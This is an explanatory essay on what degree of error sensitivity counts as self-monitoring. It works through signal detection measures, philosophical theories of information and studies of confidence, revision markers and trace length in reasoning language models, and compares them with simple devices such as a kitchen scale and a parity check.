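# How well must a system detect its own errors to count as monitoring itself?

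## What does it mean to be sensitive to one's own errors?

Error sensitivity is the degree to which a system responds differently to its own wrong outputs than to its right ones. A student who rereads an exam paper and crosses out more wrong answers than right ones has some of it. So does a language model that rates its wrong answers as less certain than its right ones or revises them more often. Researchers in psychology, philosophy and AI have not agreed on how much error sensitivity, or what kind, counts as self-monitoring.

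The problem is easy to see in reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out a long chain of steps before the final answer. These chains often contain interruptions such as "Wait, that can't be right." In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested what the word "wait" signals in OLMo-3, an open reasoning model from the Allen Institute for AI. For each maths problem, they prepared two versions of a partly finished solution, one with only correct steps and one with a single arithmetic mistake planted in it, a procedure called error injection. They let the model continue from each version and checked whether "wait" appeared within the next two sentences. After reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards correct final answers, the word appeared after 73.7% of the versions with a mistake and 25.4% of those without one. Before that stage, the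 figures were 47.1% and 19.9%, so training made the word more frequent in both cases, but much more so after mistakes.

Some of the interruptions look idle. In one solution the trained model writes "Wait, 2 is 2/1.", which questions a correct value and leaves it unchanged. But not all of them are verbal tics. Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningFlow*, mapped the structure of 1,260 solutions by five models and found that reasoning models check an earlier step in mid-solution about 19 times per solution, against about six checks of a finished answer. When a mid-solution check led to an explicit correction, the new step was more likely to be right than the old one, and more likely to feed into a correct final answer. The exact rates are somewhat uncertain, because another language model graded the individual steps. Kou and colleagues compared two such automated judges with human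 experts on a small set of sentences. One judge's labels showed revisions becoming rarer over training, while the experts' labels showed them becoming more common.

Is a system monitoring itself if it reacts to mistakes much more often than to correct steps, but still reacts to many correct steps?

Whether a system counts as monitoring itself bears on claims about its general intelligence and, for some writers, its consciousness. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind framework for comparing AI systems with people, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) list metacognition as one of ten faculties of general intelligence and define it partly as a system's ability to monitor its own cognitive processes. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) examines an item that requires metacognitive monitoring, taken from a published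 list of consciousness indicators, and offers as evidence that models predict facts about their own internal states well above chance. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) treats internal patterns that track whether a model's approach is succeeding as evidence bearing on metacognition, but leaves open whether any experience accompanies them.

Some research on animals already treats self-monitoring as evidence of self-awareness. *Three types of phenomenal consciousness and their functional roles* describes a task in which chimpanzees judge how well they can remember pictures, and presents it as a test of self-consciousness that needs no language. *Dimensions of Animal Consciousness* describes a minimal form of self-consciousness that involves only registering a difference between self and other. But *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* separates declarative metacognition, which requires the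 animal to represent its own knowledge and beliefs as such, from procedural metacognition, and ties self-awareness to the declarative kind. If a few misplaced "waits" were enough for self-monitoring, and self-monitoring were enough for a minimal self, it would be very easy for a system to qualify as having one. Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) observe in their survey, *Metacognition in LLMs*, that papers often use "metacognition" loosely, for any reflection on an output followed by a revision.

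### Answering, monitoring and control

Psychologists distinguish between answering a question, the type 1 task, and judging whether one's own answer is right, the type 2 task. Someone can be good at one and bad at the other, and *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (2026), a set of tests for language models, argues that most evaluations measure only type 1 performance. The two abilities are not fully independent, since a person who guesses blindly has no basis for telling which guesses are right. Psychologists therefore also compute metacognitive efficiency, which is type 2 performance relative to the level expected from type 1 performance.

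The standard account of how monitoring and control fit together comes from Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*. They divide a mind into an object-level, which does the remembering or problem-solving, and a meta-level, which contains a model of what the object-level is doing. Monitoring passes information from the object-level to the meta-level, which updates its model. Control passes information the other way, and starts, continues, changes or stops what the object-level does. Although information flows both ways, only the meta-level has a model of the other level. Two heads of department who tell each other about their departments also exchange information, but neither counts as a meta-level because neither is above the other.

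Monitoring and control can each occur without the other. Nelson and Narens describe a mechanism that is fully informed about a system but cannot affect it. They also note that control alone brings back no information. When a reasoning model revises its work, it is exercising control, so its revisions are evidence of monitoring only if they cluster on errors. A model that stopped to recheck its work after every tenth sentence, whatever the sentence contained, would make many revisions and even fix some mistakes, but its decision to stop would involve no monitoring.

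Nelson and Narens did not require monitoring to be accurate. In one experiment they report, students studied each item until they felt sure of recalling all of them, and then recalled 49%. Their feeling of having learned an item predicted their recall poorly, but it still determined when they stopped studying. On this view, people's judgements about their own minds are like images from a flawed telescope, in that an investigator can measure both what they show correctly and how they distort it. Because this definition sets no minimum accuracy, it needs some added measure of how well a system's flags follow its errors.

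### A thousand answers

From here on, a flag is any response that treats an output as wrong: a low confidence rating, a "no" when someone asks the system to check its answer, or a revision. Suppose a system answers 1,000 questions and gets 200 wrong. It flags 60% of the wrong answers and 20% of the right ones.

| | Flag | No flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Right answers | 160 | 640 | 800 |
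| Total | 280 | 720 | 1,000 |

The hit rate is the share of wrong outputs that the system flags, here 0.60. The false alarm rate is the share of right outputs that it flags, here 0.20. Precision is the share of flags that fall on real errors, here 120 out of 280, or 0.43. More than half of the flags are false alarms, even though the system is three times as likely to flag a wrong output as a right one, because right outputs are much more common. With fewer errors to find, precision would be even lower at the same two rates. The flags still carry information, because a flagged output has a 43% chance of being wrong and an unflagged one has an 11% chance. If the system placed its 280 flags at random, about 20% of them would fall on errors.

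Hit rate and false alarm rate both rise if a system simply becomes readier to flag. A measure called d' (d-prime), from signal detection theory, aims to separate that readiness from the ability to tell errors apart. Imagine that every answer produces some internal level of suspicion, that the levels for right answers form a bell curve, and that the levels for wrong answers form a second bell curve of the same width further up the scale. The system flags whatever exceeds a threshold. Then d' is the distance between the two peaks, in standard deviations, and the two rates are enough to recover it:

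d' = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into the point on a standard bell curve below which that proportion lies. In the example, z(0.60) is 0.25 and z(0.20) is −0.84, so d' is about 1.1. A d' of 0 means that the curves coincide and the flags carry no information about errors.

OLMo-3 after reinforcement learning happens to have almost the same d'. It was 1.09 when Kou and colleagues counted any revision marker, including "hmm" and "actually" as well as "wait". The false alarm rate was 37.8%, which with that d' implies a hit rate of about 78%. The model separates planted mistakes from correct steps about as well as the imaginary system separates its wrong answers from its right ones, but its threshold is much lower. The lower threshold raises both rates, so OLMo-3 would look like the better monitor if judged only on hits and the worse one if judged only on false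 alarms.

The last measure is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen error gets a higher error score than a randomly chosen correct output, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With a yes/no flag, only the error is flagged in 48% of such pairs (0.60 × 0.80). Both or neither are flagged in another 44%, and half of that is 22%, so the AUROC is 0.70. A system that reported its level of suspicion on a fine scale could score higher without having better information. Under the bell-curve picture above, it would score about 0.78.

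Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, prefer the AUROC to d' for type 2 judgements because the two bell curves are a reasonable assumption for signals from the outside world but a poor one for confidence in one's own answers. When the assumption fails, d' changes with the threshold. Switching to the AUROC does not solve this for a yes/no flag, which supplies only one threshold from which to draw the curve. Fleming and Lau also reverse the convention used here by counting high confidence in a right answer as the hit. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) does the same for a language model's "yes" to its own correct answer. Under their convention, the system in the table has a hit rate of 0.80 and a false alarm rate of 0.40. Both conventions give the same d' and the same AUROC.

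None of these measures tests whether stated confidence matches actual accuracy. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, give the example of someone who reports 100% confidence in every right answer and 99% in every wrong one. These ratings separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly, giving an AUROC of 1, but anyone who took the 99% at face value would be badly misled.

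An error can also leave a trace in a system that never flags it. A language model processes each fragment of text through many layers of arithmetic, and the numbers it produces along the way are called hidden states. A probe is a small classifier that an experimenter trains to read something from those numbers. Given hidden states from many answers, each labelled right or wrong, the probe learns which combinations of numbers tend to accompany mistakes, and it can then assign an error score to new answers. A probe's AUROC looks just like one for a confidence rating, but it shows that the experimenter can detect the errors, not that the model does. Liu and colleagues make this distinction in their survey when discussing a probe that improved a model's decisions about when to use outside tools. The improvement relied on an outside intervention, and the model had not made the judgement itself.

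### Whether, how much and from what

Three questions about a table like the one above are easy to confuse: whether the system is sensitive to its errors at all, how sensitive it is, and what makes it sensitive.

Enough data will settle the first question even when the answer to the second is "hardly any". Suppose a system flags 22% of its wrong answers and 20% of its right ones. Over 1,000 answers, 200 of them wrong, that difference could not be distinguished from chance. Over 100,000 answers with the same share of errors, it is more than six times its standard error, and a researcher could report it with great confidence. The AUROC would be 0.51 in both cases. Servajean and Servajean faced this problem when they tested GPT-5 and two other models on 10,000 to 20,000 trials per task. Because that many trials can make a negligible effect statistically significant, they fixed in advance a range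 of differences too small to matter in practice.

The third question is harder because the table does not contain the answer. Suppose 280 of the 1,000 questions are hard and the system gets 120 of them wrong, while the other 720 are easy and it gets 80 of them wrong. A rule that flags every hard question, regardless of the system's answer, would make 120 true flags and 160 false ones. These counts match every cell of the table, so the precision, d' and AUROC are also the same. The difficulty confound is this kind of link between flags and errors, which exists only because hard questions produce more of both.

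The planted mistakes in the OLMo-3 experiment avoid this trap, since the problem is the same in both versions and only the error differs. But the experimenters wrote the mistake, so a model that reacts to it may be reacting to bad arithmetic on the page, regardless of who wrote it. That possibility is a difficulty for the claims about a minimal self. Burnell and colleagues' taxonomy deliberately covers what a system can accomplish and stays neutral on how. That is reasonable for comparing capabilities, but a high score under such a scheme could not show which kind of process produced it.

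### Four bars

A bar, in what follows, is a condition that error sensitivity might have to meet to count as self-monitoring. There are four candidates.

1. Beating chance: the system flags its wrong outputs more often than its right ones, by more than luck would explain.
2. Reliability: the flags catch enough of the errors, and spare enough of the right answers, for someone to act on them.
3. Domain generality: the sensitivity holds up on kinds of task other than those on which the monitor was trained or first shown to work.
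4. Counterfactual dependence: the flag would have been absent had the error been absent, and present had it been present.

The conditions on the list are separate, so a system can meet a later one and fail an earlier one. If the system in the table kept its 60% and 20% figures on law, chemistry and chess, it would pass domain generality but still fail any standard of reliability that requires most flags to be correct. A routine that redoes every addition and flags any result that differs passes counterfactual dependence for sums and is very reliable there, but it has no domain generality. The rule that flags hard questions comfortably beats chance, and might do so in any subject where difficulty is easy to recognise. But it fails counterfactual dependence completely, because it would still have flagged a hard question if the system had answered it correctly.

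## Is beating chance enough?

Beating chance looks like the least demanding of the four bars, but it has respectable support. According to one philosophical theory, a signal only has to change the probability of something to carry natural information about it, as smoke does about fire. Psychologists have also treated any link between people's confidence and their accuracy as a sign that they are aware of some of what they know.

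### How much must a signal tell?

An older theory set a much stricter standard. Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, held that a signal carries the information that something is the case only if the signal makes the probability of that being the case 1. A fuel gauge reading carries the information that there is petrol in the tank only if the tank cannot be empty when the gauge gives that reading. By this standard, a flag carries the information that an answer is wrong only if the system never flags a right answer, so a system whose flags were correct 99 times out of 100 would fail.

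Dretske gave three reasons for this. Suppose the threshold were 0.9. A signal could then make each of two facts 91% probable but both together only 83% probable, so it would carry each piece of information but not the two combined. Information could also be lost in transmission, because a chain of two links, each 91% dependable, might leave the final probability below 0.9 even though each link met the threshold. Finally, any threshold below 1 is arbitrary and weakens the connection between information and knowledge. Someone who draws a ball at random from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones does not know that it is red, and Dretske saw no reason to suppose that they have the information that it is.

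In *Probability and information*, Suppes (1983) replied that real instruments never meet this standard. Particle counters miss some particles and register some that are not there, yet it would be absurd to conclude that experiments with them convey no information. He accepted the first two consequences, because people do trust a conclusion less when it rests on many uncertain premises, and information does decay as it passes from one source to another. He did not discuss the bag of balls.

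Dretske's point about arbitrary thresholds can support an argument for the lowest bar. If certainty is out of reach and every threshold short of it is arbitrary, the natural alternative is to have no threshold and count any change in probability. Scarantino (2015) does this in *Information as a Probabilistic Difference Maker*. A signal carries what he calls incremental information about a state if it makes that state more or less probable than it was on the background data alone. Unlike Dretske's definition, his account separates this from the degree of overall support, which is how probable the state is once the signal has arrived.

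Scarantino's distinction matches the first two bars. In the example of the thousand answers, a flag raises the probability of an error from 20% to 43%. Scarantino measures the increase as the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, which here is about 1.1 bits. The overall support is the probability of an error given a flag, which is still only 43%. It can therefore be correct to call the flags informative and also to refuse to rely on them.

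Other probabilistic theories differ over what else a signal needs. For the philosopher Brian Skyrms, a signal's informational content is just how much it changes the probability of each possible state of the world. For representation, Nicholas Shea also requires a history of natural selection for using the sign, which turns the information it carries into representational content (Stegmann 2015, *Prospects for Probabilistic Theories of Natural Information*). On Shea's view, a signal could carry information about errors without representing them.

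Even when beating chance is treated only as a test for information, whether a rule passes depends on what the observer already knows, because Scarantino makes information relative to background data. The rule from the first section flags every hard question. For someone who does not know which questions are hard, a flag raises the probability of an error from 20% to 43%, but for someone who already knows that the question is hard, the probability is 43% with or without the flag.

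Sebastián and Artiga, in *Information and Metacognition*, describe a problem for theories that use only probabilities to explain what a brain state is about. When someone watches a red object move, separate parts of the visual system process its colour and its motion, and a later brain state combines them. That later state correlates with the object, but at least as well with the earlier motion signal, which helped to cause it. A theory that uses only probabilities therefore has trouble explaining why the later state is about the object and not about the brain's own activity. The same problem arises when a system flags its own errors. A flag that correlates with errors will also correlate with whatever causes them, such as an obscure question or a long calculation, and the correlations alone do not settle which of these the flag is about.

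A defender of the probabilistic theory of information can answer that a system can carry information about an error without representing it. This answer saves the theory, but it means that carrying information about an error isn't enough for self-monitoring, and the lowest bar depends on its being enough.

### Confidence as a test of awareness

Psychologists who study unconscious knowledge use a test very close to the lowest bar. In a typical experiment, people look at strings of letters that follow hidden rules. The experimenter then tells them that there were rules and asks them to sort new strings by whether they fit the rules. Participants might get 60% right without being able to explain how. The experimenter asks for a confidence rating after each answer to find out whether they are aware of knowing anything.

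In *Assumptions of Subjective Measures of Unconscious Mental States*, Dienes (2004) examines the zero correlation criterion, which counts knowledge as unconscious if a person's confidence is unrelated to their accuracy. Any positive relation indicates that at least some of the knowledge is conscious. The reasoning comes from higher-order thought theory, which holds that a mental state is conscious when the person has a suitable thought about being in it. People who are equally confident when they know and when they guess apparently have no thought that distinguishes the two.

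A correlation between confidence and accuracy shows only that at least some of the knowledge is conscious. In many of these experiments, people do better than chance even on the answers they call pure guesses, and better still on the answers they feel sure of. Dienes concludes that they are using both conscious and unconscious knowledge, and warns that researchers who look only for a correlation can miss the unconscious knowledge when even a little conscious knowledge is present. The test can also miss conscious knowledge. If people use the rating scale inconsistently, the measured correlation gets weaker, and it may be too weak to detect in an experiment of ordinary size.

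Confidence can also track accuracy for the wrong reason. Someone might notice that an answer came quickly and infer that it was probably not a guess. Their confidence ratings would then track their accuracy, but on the version of the theory that Dienes uses, this inference does not make the original knowledge conscious. He cites a study in which telling people that they were underconfident reduced the measured amount of unconscious knowledge for one of two sets of rules, possibly because they began looking for such cues.

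So the criterion is more persuasive when there is no correlation than when there is one. Researchers who use it also assume that the people in the experiment can have thoughts about their own minds, and test whether they had one on this occasion. Whether a language model or an instrument has that ability is the question here, so a positive correlation is weaker evidence in their case.

### A detectable difference can be negligible

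The system in the first section, which flags 22% of its wrong answers and 20% of its right ones (a d' of about 0.07), can be shown to beat chance only in a large experiment. With 100 answers of each kind, luck alone would produce a gap at least that large most of the time. With 10,000 of each, it would do so about once in 2,000 experiments. A researcher would need roughly 6,500 answers of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

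The system and its usefulness stay the same throughout. If a fifth of its answers are wrong, a flag raises the probability of an error from 20% to 21.6%, or about 0.11 bits on Scarantino's measure. A real system will almost never flag right and wrong answers at exactly the same rate, and it is easy to ask a language model thousands of questions. With enough questions, a researcher could show that nearly any system is above or below chance, so beating chance reveals very little about a system.

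Requiring a minimum sensitivity, such as a d' of 0.5, would exclude this system, but it would not exclude one that meets the minimum without doing anything that looks like monitoring.

### Sensitivity that comes free

Suppose an observer must say whether a faint pattern is drifting left or right. *Signal Detection Theory Analysis of Type 1 and Type 2 Data* (Maniscalco and Lau, 2014) sets out the standard model in detail. In this model, each pattern produces a single number inside the observer, the evidence x. Values from rightward patterns form a bell curve centred on +0.5, and values from leftward patterns form one centred on −0.5. Both curves have a standard deviation of 1, so the observer's d' on the task itself is 1. The observer answers "right" when x is above 0 and "left" when it is below. For either kind of pattern, the chance of a correct answer is the area under its curve on the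 correct side of 0, about 69%.

Suppose the observer's confidence is just the distance of x from 0. If the answer is "right", the odds that it is correct are the height of the rightward curve at x divided by the height of the leftward curve there, which for these curves is e to the power x. The odds are even when x is 0, 2.7 to 1 (a 73% chance of being correct) when x is 1, and 7.4 to 1 (88%) when x is 2. The odds for "left" answers are the same at −x. Answers are therefore more likely to be correct when x is farther from 0, so confidence follows accuracy.

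To find the AUROC, pick one right and one wrong answer at random and ask how often the right one lies further from the line:

AUROC = [∫ φ(x + 0.5) Φ(0.5 − x) dx] / [Φ(0.5) Φ(−0.5)], with x running from 0 to infinity

φ is the height of a standard bell curve, and Φ is the area under it to the left of a point. The first factor in the integral gives the wrong answers at distance x, and the second gives the right answers beyond x. The denominator adjusts for the overall shares of right and wrong answers. The result is 0.141 divided by 0.213, or about 0.66.

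If this observer flags every answer whose evidence lies within 0.5 of the line, it will flag 49% of its wrong answers and 28% of its right ones. That difference is much bigger than the gap between 22% and 20%, and a few hundred trials would normally be enough to detect it. But the observer has no separate monitor. It uses one number, first to answer and then to say how sure it is.

The free sensitivity also grows as the observer gets better at the task:

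| d' on the task | Answers correct | AUROC of confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 69% | 0.66 |
| 2 | 84% | 0.80 |
| 3 | 93% | 0.90 |

Requiring a system to beat chance by some minimum margin therefore cannot solve the problem, because a skilled enough observer will exceed any minimum short of perfection. Suppose a kitchen scale sorts parcels by whether they weigh more or less than one kilogram, and displays how far each reading was from that limit. If its readings are slightly noisy, its mistakes will cluster near the limit, so the displayed distance predicts them. The distance separates the scale's right answers from its wrong ones at well above chance, but hardly anyone would say that the scale monitors itself.

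### Subtracting what comes free

Maniscalco and Lau's measure, meta-d', uses the free sensitivity as a baseline. It is the d' that an ideal observer of the kind just described would need to produce a person's confidence ratings. It has the same units as the person's actual d' on the task, so researchers can compare the two directly. Their ratio, meta-d' divided by d', is the M-ratio, the best-known measure of metacognitive efficiency. Suppose someone answers 84% of questions correctly, with a d' of 2, but their confidence has an AUROC of only 0.66. Their meta-d' is about 1 and their M-ratio about 0.5, because their ratings are only as good as those of an ideal observer with half their sensitivity.

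The M-ratio answers part of the objection, because it stops a researcher from crediting a system with better monitoring merely for being better at the task. But the observer with a single number has an M-ratio of exactly 1, and so does the kitchen scale if its noise fits the model. A score of 1 means that confidence has lost none of the information behind the answer, which is possible without any monitor. A score below 1 means that some of that information was lost. Only a score above 1 suggests that confidence draws on information that the answer did not use.

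The M-ratio is also imperfect. Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, compared it with other measures and found none clearly better. The measures that do not adjust for task performance all depended strongly on it. *Measuring metacognitive performance* found that the M-ratio still depends weakly on task performance, and that its test-retest reliability is quite poor with the usual number of trials. According to *Dynamic influences on static measures of metacognition*, the M-ratio also changes with how cautious people are, so a person who trades accuracy for speed can appear to have gained or lost self-knowledge. A score slightly above 1 in a small experiment is therefore weak evidence of a second source of information.

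### One stream of evidence or two

*Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making* (Fleming and Daw, 2017) compares three models of how confidence arises. In a first-order model, a single internal state drives both the choice and the confidence, as it does in the left-right observer. In a postdecisional model, the system adds evidence that arrives after the choice to the original total. In a second-order model, the choice and the confidence are based on separate but correlated samples of evidence. The system uses its confidence sample and the choice it made to estimate how likely that choice was to be right. One person could use the same calculation to judge another's answer after glimpsing the same pattern.

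A first-order observer can be unsure, but in a two-way choice it can never conclude that it has made a mistake. It gives whichever answer its evidence favours, so its confidence in that answer cannot fall below 50%. With more possible answers the minimum is lower, and the observer could correctly regard its best guess as probably wrong, but it still could not regard any particular alternative as better. In the other two models, an observer can regard an alternative as better, because the evidence behind its confidence may disagree with its choice.

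The second-order model comes closer to what Nelson and Narens meant by a meta-level, since it includes a model of how the choice was made. In one of Fleming and Daw's simulations, the confidence sample favours neither answer, but the system is still about 70% confident because it takes into account that its choices are usually right. It detects errors best when the confidence sample is precise, and loses this ability as the confidence and choice samples become identical. The simulations also produce M-ratios above 1 when the confidence sample is much better than the choice sample. Fleming and Daw report seeing such scores routinely in experiments with people, though Maniscalco and Lau had suggested that they might come from estimation error or shifting criteria.

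It is hard to tell from behaviour which model is correct. People's confidence typically rises with the strength of the evidence when they are right and falls with it when they are wrong. All three models predict this, so it does not show that people detect their own errors. When the first-order observer gets a strong pattern wrong, noise has only just carried the evidence across the decision boundary, so its confidence is low.

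A more telling test compares confidence ratings made before and after the choice. In a second-order system, the choice is a clue to the hidden evidence behind it, so ratings made afterwards should follow accuracy more closely. Fleming and Daw cite an experiment by Siedlecka and colleagues in which people judged whether a word was the solution to an anagram they had studied. People who rated their confidence after deciding were better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones than people who rated it before. The result fits the second-order model, although people who rate later may also have had more time to gather evidence.

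Some researchers accept only second-order processing as metacognitive. *Judgments of agency are affected by sensory noise without recruiting metacognitive processing* applied this standard to people's sense of being in control of an outcome. Their ratings depended on the outcome's delay and on sensory noise, as a metacognitive judgement would. But a first-order model could also produce this pattern, and the study concluded that the judgements involved no metacognitive processing. This standard is much higher than beating chance, and it concerns how a system produces its error flags, which counts of hits and false alarms can't establish by themselves.

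### Confidence in language models

Servajean and Servajean argue that researchers should use meta-d' for AI systems wherever they can, and their results show why. They gave GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 three tasks: judging whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted a "the" from it. The models rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The AUROC of those ratings mostly followed how well the models did the tasks, with a rank correlation of 0.9 between AUROC and d'. For example, DeepSeek's model had a higher AUROC on the positive-or-negative task than Mistral's had on the speech-or-writing task, but Mistral's had the higher M-ratio. Anyone who looked only at AUROC would have credited DeepSeek's model with better monitoring when it mainly had the easier task.

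The M-ratios ranged from about 0.65 to about 0.90, all reliably below 1. The models' confidence tracked their accuracy well above chance, but less well than an ideal first-order observer's would without a separate monitor. The scores can be explained without such a monitor, though a noisy one could also score below 1. The experimenters also asked for the answer and the rating in a single prompt, which may have left the models little opportunity to check their answers. Servajean and Servajean do not claim that the models genuinely monitor themselves.

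Meta-d' is hard to apply to most questions that people put to language models. It needs a two-way choice, such as left or right, from which to calculate d', and most of these questions are open-ended, such as "Who wrote *Middlemarch*?" Treating right and wrong answers as the two classes does not solve the problem, because d' and meta-d' then both come from the same table of correctness against confidence, which forces their ratio close to 1 for any model. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, therefore withdraws the M-ratios that an earlier version had reported for factual questions. The small differences that remained between models mostly reflected how widely confidence varied among right answers compared with wrong ones. Servajean and Servajean also acknowledge that relabelling open-ended answers in this way may break the measure's assumptions, so the two papers disagree less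 than they first appear to.

Cacioli instead measures how much of the uncertainty about whether an answer is right is removed by knowing the model's confidence. For four small open models answering trivia questions, this share was 15% to 30%, and the AUROC was 0.76 to 0.85. The latest version of the paper also drops an earlier finding that less accurate models had more informative confidence. The automatic marker had been rejecting correct answers that appeared inside longer sentences, which penalised the wordier models. Once Cacioli corrected the marking, the relation weakened on one set of questions and disappeared on another.

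The new measure adjusts for how often a model is right, but it does not show how much of the sensitivity comes from the process that produced the answer, without any separate monitoring. In this experiment, much of it probably did. Cacioli measured the model's confidence as the average log-probability it had assigned to the words of its own answer, and the model had used those same probabilities to produce the answer. This is very close to the observer with a single number. Cacioli acknowledges this, and defines monitoring as the ability of an internal signal to separate right answers from wrong ones, without requiring a distinct second-order system. That definition works for someone deciding which answers to trust, but under it the kitchen scale would also count as monitoring itself.

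## Which bars can a simple rule pass?

The kitchen scale suggests that beating chance is too weak a requirement, but some very simple devices also meet, or nearly meet, the more demanding conditions. A rule about the length of an answer, an extra bit in a computer's memory, and a few components that compare digits inside a small language model each pass at least one of the four bars, though few people would say that any of them monitors anything.

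### Doubting long answers

Reasoning models usually write a longer reasoning trace (the text before the final answer) when their answer is wrong than when it is right. A simple rule that flags answers with long traces can therefore catch errors without anyone reading the traces.

Suppose the lengths for right and wrong answers form two bell curves of the same width, with wrong answers running half a standard deviation longer. Pick one answer of each kind at random. On average the wrong one is longer by 0.5 standard deviations, but both lengths vary, so the difference between them has a spread of √2. The chance that the wrong answer is the longer one is

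AUROC = Φ(0.5 / √2) = Φ(0.354) ≈ 0.64

A rule that flags everything above the midpoint between the averages for right and wrong answers catches 60% of the wrong answers and flags 40% of the right ones. If 200 of 1,000 answers are wrong, the rule makes 120 true flags and about 320 false ones, a precision of 27%, compared with 20% for random flagging. A stricter cut-off, 1.5 standard deviations above the average for right answers, raises precision to 37% but catches only 16% of the errors.

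The rule often does better on real traces. In *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models*, Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025) tested six reasoning models on ten sets of questions. For one model, OpenThinker2-32B, trace length predicted errors with an AUROC between 0.62 and 0.81, depending on the questions. Averaged over all the questions, the AUROC of length was within 0.02 or 0.03 of the AUROC of the confidence each model stated when asked. So anyone who counts stated confidence as self-monitoring because it predicts errors this well has to explain why trace length does not count too.

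Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *The Shape of Overthinking*, looked for a better signal than length. They had Qwen3-8B, an open reasoning model, solve 60 problems from AIME, an American maths competition, 100 times each. The same model, with its reasoning mode off, then scored every line of the 6,000 traces for backtracking, defined as questioning, retracting or redoing earlier work. Backtracks within 500 words of each other formed a burst. On the 2024 problems, wrong traces contained 4.8 bursts on average and right traces 1.9. The first backtrack typically came at about 2,000 words in right traces and 3,000 in wrong ones, so repeated late corrections were a sign of failure but an early one was not.

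Yet a plain word limit did better than a filter built on bursts:

| Traces discarded | Accuracy of the rest, 2024 | Share discarded, 2024 | Accuracy of the rest, 2025 | Share discarded, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.2% | 0% | 64.5% | 0% |
| Over 12,000 words | 80.6% | 29.9% | 71.7% | 38.7% |
| Over 10,000 words | 82.9% | 38.6% | 68.0% | 50.0% |
| Over 8,000 words | 71.9% | 49.9% | 54.4% | 61.5% |
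| Flagged by the burst filter | 77.8% | 47.4% | 68.0% | 55.6% |

The 12,000-word limit beat the burst filter in both years while discarding fewer traces. At a 2,000-word limit, accuracy fell to 10.0% and 6.7%, probably because most problems had no surviving traces and were scored as zero, not because short traces are usually wrong. Those percentages are exactly 3 and 2 problems out of 30, which suggests that accuracy was averaged across all the problems in this way. If so, the gains at 12,000 words can't come from throwing out hard problems, since that would lower the average, and shorter traces must have been right more often than longer ones on the same problem.

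The length rule might work only because hard questions tend to take longer to answer. Devic and colleagues tested this on 10,000 maths questions that GPT-4o had graded for difficulty, and found that length still predicted errors among questions of the same grade.

Length tracks something besides difficulty, but it isn't clear that it tracks the error. *Frustratingly Easy Majority Voting Using Length Conditioning* (2026) gives two possible reasons why wrong answers run long. Mistaken reasoning may lead to dead ends, or the cause may be GRPO, a common training method that divides the penalty for a wrong answer by its length, so long failures are penalized less. That division can't be the only cause, because length predicted errors about as well when Devic and colleagues trained a model with a variant of GRPO that lacks it. Dead ends would connect length to mistakes, but a model can also produce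 a long trace and end up right, or make an early mistake and never detect it. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) found that on questions a model could sometimes solve, accuracy dropped when traces were much shorter than usual as well as when they were much longer. The length rule misses all of those short failures. Even when it flags a real error, there is little reason to think the trace would have been short if the answer had been right.

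The rule's performance also varies a good deal between tasks. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measured AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.97 on open-ended maths but 0.52 to 0.80 on multiple-choice questions, where lengths vary less. Length generally lost more performance than the other signals tested when applied to questions it hadn't been fitted on. Counting words like "maybe" and "wait" instead gave an AUROC of 0.81 for one model, but this fell to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, after Althoubi removed the effect of length. The direction may even reverse when models pick out causal relations in a text. In *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025), most models did slightly better with longer traces, although the link was weak.

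Althoubi found that, on open-ended maths, length predicted errors just as well in models without reasoning (0.88 on average) as in models with it (0.87). Devic and colleagues found that length became a useful signal only after reasoning training, but Althoubi's results count against taking this as a sign that the model had acquired some knowledge of its own uncertainty.

### One extra bit

Computers store data as ones and zeros, and noise occasionally flips one into the other. A parity check can detect such a flip with one extra bit. The device adds a 0 to a block of seven bits if the number of ones is even and a 1 if it is odd, so every stored block of eight bits has an even number of ones. For example, 1011001 has four ones, so the device adds a 0. When the device reads the block back, it counts the ones again and reports an error if the number is odd.

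Suppose each of the eight bits has a 1% chance of flipping, independently of the others.

Chance that at least one bit flips = 1 − 0.99⁸ = 7.73%

Chance that an odd number of bits flip = (1 − 0.98⁸) / 2 = 7.46%

The 0.98 is 0.99 minus 0.01. Raised to the eighth power, it gives the chance of an even number of flips minus the chance of an odd number, and the two chances add up to 1. The check catches every block with an odd number of flips, which is 97% of corrupted blocks. In 10,000 blocks, it catches about 746 with one flipped bit and misses about 26 with two. It never flags an intact block, so all of its flags are correct and its AUROC is 0.98.

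This is far better than anything the length rule achieves, but the device has no false alarms only if the extra bit counts as part of the block. About one alarm in eight comes from a flip in the extra bit alone, when the seven data bits are correct. The device's reliability also depends on flips being rare and independent. If each bit had a 10% chance of flipping, it would catch only 73% of corrupted blocks, and if faults always flipped two neighbouring bits together, it would catch none.

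The alarm depends on the error, whereas length does not. Flipping any one bit of an intact block sets off the alarm, and flipping it back turns the alarm off. The alarm misses errors only when an even number of bits are flipped, because the count of 1s is then still even.

The parity check works equally well on music, letters and bank balances, but it lacks domain generality because its task is always to check whether a block has changed since the device stored it. If a bank's software miscalculates a balance and stores the wrong figure, the parity check will not detect the error.

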